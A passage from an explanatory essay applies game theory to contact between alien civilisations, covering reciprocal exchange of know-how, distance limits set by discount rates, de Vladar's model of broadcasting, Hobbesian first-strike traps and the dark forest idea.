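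The plan is weak in practice because anyone with a large enough transmitter could send the other nine tenths without asking for anything in return. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* warns against treating a civilisation as a single rational actor. The aliens might be just as divided, with one group selling what another gives away.

The social psychologist Albert Harrison also expected reciprocity to be widespread. In an interview quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he noted that every human culture and many other species depend at least partly on exchange. But he was more hopeful than Brin about the implications. He argued that cooperative societies tend to last longer than those that rely on threats and force, citing the decline of violence on Earth and the absence of wars between democracies. If the oldest civilisations are the most cooperative, a generous first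 message is more likely to bring a generous reply.

This evidence covers only how members of one species treat one another. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) object that a civilisation that is peaceful at home might not be peaceful towards other civilisations. Following Brin's advice would also do little harm if Harrison is right, because a cooperative civilisation would probably forgive a cautious first offer.

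Other civilisations may know about us and deliberately withhold everything. In 1973, the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that advanced civilisations are common but have set Earth aside as a kind of nature reserve. They might want to study an undisturbed planet, or think that their technology would harm us. Lee Billings wrote on Centauri Dreams that an encyclopedia solving every problem would leave the galaxy "suddenly devoid of unknown frontiers", and people might stop trying to discover anything themselves.

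A policy of silence explains the lack of contact only if every civilisation within range keeps to it. If 100 civilisations could contact Earth and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying silent, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them will. Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, insists that any explanation of the silence must account for exceptions to the policy. A single dominant civilisation could enforce a ban on contact, but its existence would be a further assumption.

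The lack of detected signals is also only weak evidence that other civilisations are ungenerous. Brin notes that even a benevolent civilisation would need enormous resources to run a beacon that shines in all directions for millions of years. It would need far fewer to aim a narrow beam at each promising planet in turn, perhaps once a year or once a millennium, and ask whether anyone is there yet. Most telescopes observe a small patch of sky at a time and would probably miss such a beam.

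### How far apart trading partners can be

Two civilisations could keep exchanging know-how, as the steelmakers did, if the discount factor δ is at least ΔR/R, where ΔR is the value of exclusivity and R is the value of shared use.

One round of exchange between stars lasts T years, the time a signal takes to travel there and back. A civilisation that stops sending will keep receiving for T years, because its partner takes T/2 years to notice and the last signals the partner sent before noticing take another T/2 years to arrive.

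Suppose each civilisation discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ, so that δ = e^(−ρT). The exchange then holds if

e^(−ρT) ≥ ΔR/R, or equivalently T ≤ ln(R/ΔR)/ρ

With R = 10, ΔR = 4 and a discount rate of 1 per cent, T can be at most about 92 years, so the partners can be up to 46 light years apart. At 0.1 per cent, the limit is 458 light years. The table gives the greatest distance in light years for other values. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows what ρ or ΔR/R would be.

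| Yearly discount rate | ΔR/R = 0.01 | ΔR/R = 0.4 | ΔR/R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 46 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2,303 | 458 | 112 |
| 0.01% | 23,026 | 4,581 | 1,116 |

Sagan and Drake guessed that the galaxy has a million civilisations at least as advanced as ours, which would put the nearest about 300 light years away. A question and its answer would take about 600 years. With ΔR/R = 0.4, the two civilisations could trade only if their discount rate was below about 0.15 per cent a year.

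The rate at which two civilisations discount future benefits has to include the risk that one of them collapses or loses interest. Even if both cared about the distant future as much as the present, they would need to expect the exchange to last at least 655 years on average. Humans have used radio for little more than a century. Long-lived agents, such as an AI that can copy and repair itself, might meet this condition more easily if their goals also stayed the same.

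If two civilisations transmit continuously instead of waiting for each answer, each receives new know-how every year once the first signals have arrived, rather than once per round trip. But this doesn't let them trade over longer distances. If R and ΔR are now yearly values, a cheat gains ΔR a year for T years, with a present value of ΔR(1 − δ)/ρ. It then loses R − ΔR a year for ever, with a present value of δ(R − ΔR)/ρ. The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ ΔR/R, as before.

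Distance can make ΔR smaller. Two civilisations 100 light years apart don't compete for customers, so the main reasons to withhold technology would be the energy needed to transmit it and the fear of arming a future enemy. If ΔR is then only 1 per cent of R, the limit at a discount rate of 1 per cent rises from 46 to 230 light years.

Know-how can also lose value on the way. If each recipient has independently worked out half of it by the time it arrives, each side gets 5 from its partner's unit instead of 10. The ratio that determines the maximum distance then doubles to 0.8, and that distance falls from 46 to 11 light years. The exchange also ends if one side runs out of new ideas, which could happen to a civilisation that already knows everything physics allows.

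### Trusting the first sender

The calculation assumes an exchange that is already running. To start one, a civilisation has to send first, perhaps to an uninhabited planet. The recipient can take the know-how and stay hidden, and the sender can't tell a hidden recipient from an empty planet. The beam also spreads and continues past its target, so other civilisations may receive it too.

The recipient has to decide whether to use what it receives. A US report, *Possibility of Intelligent Life Elsewhere in the Universe* (1977), warned that a hostile civilisation could send messages that appear beneficial, and recommended caution about accepting any advice at first. For example, a design for a medical machine could contain a function that its builders don't understand.

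Some knowledge is safer to accept because the recipient can check it. A mathematical proof can be verified without trusting its sender, and a claim about a distant star can be tested with a telescope. A self-running machine is much harder to check, especially if the recipient is far behind the sender. A careful recipient would therefore accept theory before machines. This order also suits a cautious sender, who can stop before sending the designs that would be most dangerous if misused.

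In *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, Smith reports that the psychologists Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi recommend building trust by slowly raising the stakes. In their simulations of about 100,000 rounds of a simple game, players were more likely to cooperate if they expected the other side to make the same choice. Fischer and Avrashi conclude that a first message should express similarity and reveal nothing about human technology, biology or goals, because any detail might show the aliens how different we are.

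This approach would be slow. With a partner 300 light years away, ten steps that each wait for a reply would take 6,000 years. It also conflicts with trade, since a civilisation that reveals nothing about its technology can't show that it has anything worth buying.

A probe could solve part of this problem if its owner let it negotiate. It could release a design in stages, exchanging each for information from the recipient. Its owner would still wait years to receive that information, but the recipient could cheat for only a few hours. The main danger is that the recipient might seize the probe and read its memory, so the owner would have to rely on encryption or send only know-how it was willing to lose.

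### The risk of being noticed

Before exchanging technology, a civilisation has to decide whether to reveal itself. Its location, like technology, is information it can't take back once shared. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012, *International Journal of Astrobiology*) models the choice between only listening and also broadcasting.

In the model, broadcasting reduces a civilisation's payoff by c, and if two civilisations both broadcast, each receives a reward. A communicative civilisation does no harm. A belligerent one that stays silent inflicts a loss e on any civilisation that broadcasts. The table shows our payoffs with c = 1, a reward of 200 and e = 1,000, values that de Vladar used in one example.

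| | They only listen | They also broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| We only listen | 0 | 2 |
| We broadcast to a communicative civilisation | −1 | 200 |
| We broadcast to a belligerent civilisation | −1,001 | 200 |

If both sides listen, neither gains by broadcasting alone, which could explain why the galaxy seems silent. But mutual broadcasting is also an equilibrium, and the greater danger in this example is being the only one to broadcast. With these numbers, the game with belligerent civilisations is not a prisoner's dilemma, although De Vladar describes it as one, because the best reply to a broadcaster is to broadcast and get 200 instead of 2. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if mutual contact were worth less than 2.

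Whether broadcasting is worth the risk depends on how many others broadcast. If one civilisation in ten is belligerent, broadcasting has the higher expected payoff when more than 34 per cent of civilisations broadcast. If half are belligerent, the threshold is 72 per cent.

Nobody knows either share, so de Vladar treated all values as equally likely and looked for the frequency of broadcasting that would give the same expected payoff whether or not conditions favoured it. That frequency is approximately 2(c + 1)/e, or 0.4 per cent of the stars we listen to when c = 1 and e = 1,000. This holds only if the reward is well below e/6. If the reward is above e/6, as a reward of 200 is when e = 1,000, the recommendation is never to broadcast.

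Oddly, a larger reward makes broadcasting less attractive in De Vladar's model. He explains that we can then make less effort, but the result comes from requiring equal payoffs in good and bad conditions. An agent that had the same beliefs but maximised its expected payoff would do the opposite, broadcasting to nobody if the reward was below 503 and to everybody if it was above.

De Vladar also tried realistic figures, setting the loss from exploitation at €10 trillion, about ten times an estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. Under the rule, humanity would then message between 10 and 100 of the million stars in one detailed survey, or a couple after allowing for stars without civilisations. But €10 trillion is only about a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year. If the loss were a thousand times larger, as it might be if humanity died out, the rule would allow less than one message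 in total to the million stars.

De Vladar thinks such an attack is very unlikely, because few resources would be worth an interstellar journey, and supports a programme of active messages. The model is therefore useful for comparing assumptions but only weakly supports that policy. It also treats each contact as a single game, although de Vladar acknowledges that repeated play is highly relevant.

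### Fear of a first strike

A civilisation might attack another because it fears being attacked, a situation that political theorists call a Hobbesian trap. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think first contact could lead to one, because neither side could explain its intentions. Their analysis is informal, but invented payoffs can show how the trap works.

| | They hold fire | They attack |
|---|---|---|
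| We hold fire | 10 | −100 |
| We attack | 5 | −50 |

Both sides do best if neither attacks. But holding fire is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will attack is below 1 in 11. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold fire, both do better by attacking, which is why game theorists call attacking the risk-dominant choice here.

The gains from trade can change this result. Suppose the two expect to exchange technology for a long time, which raises the payoff from mutual peace from 10 to 105. Not attacking is then better as long as the chance of being attacked is below two thirds. Steven Firth makes a similar argument in a 2023 paper described in Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*. He attributes the trap to too much concern with risk, and argues that both sides would recognise the large benefits of exchanging information.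 He also argues that aliens with advanced technology would have had to learn to cooperate with one another, which is reasonable but doesn't show that they would cooperate with us.

Kuusela and Roy tested the trap in a simulation. In it, civilisations become more advanced over time, and an attack always destroys a weaker target within range. A civilisation's payoff is −1 if another destroys it. Hiding also has a negative payoff, and so does attacking, mainly for moral reasons. Otherwise the payoff is 0. If attacking has a payoff of −0.1, for instance, a strike is worthwhile when it reduces the attacker's risk of destruction by more than 10 percentage points.

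Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe in these simulations. Even civilisations that preferred not to harm others sometimes attacked first when they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want later. But the civilisations could only hide, attack or do nothing. They couldn't trade, so none had anything to gain from a neighbour's progress. The simulations also left out the time that light and weapons take to travel between civilisations. In reality, a target could overtake its attacker while the weapon was on its way, or survive and retaliate.

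The dark forest, an idea from Liu Cixin's novels, holds that a civilisation should destroy any other it finds, though other civilisations might see the attack. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses the games of survival, deterrence and first contact in those books. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a crowded galaxy. Finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. If they haven't destroyed one another, something may be preventing attacks, and two civilisations that both believe this can avoid attacking each other.

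Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, shows that the possibility of unseen civilisations undermines any confident advice on whether to strike or collaborate. Of the 16 analyses of this choice that Dam reviewed, ten assume that the set of players is known. In Dam's model, a civilisation tries to survive as long as possible but can never be sure it has found everyone nearby. An unseen civilisation might punish a strike, reward restraint or do the reverse.

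In Dam's example, a civilisation has a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, the civilisation's expected survival is 2.63 steps if it strikes the neighbour and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilisation intervenes is at most 44.5 per cent. Over about 200 steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. The limit is always below 50 per cent unless the civilisation makes further assumptions about the unseen ones or knows that every other choice would destroy it.

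The same limit applies to collaboration, so Dam's result doesn't support sharing technology with everyone either. Under one set of assumptions, in which a civilisation knows its partner completely and expects no help from anyone unseen, collaborating does better than striking and can remain the best choice even when an unseen civilisation is almost certain to act. Few civilisations could know a partner that well from signals decades or centuries old.
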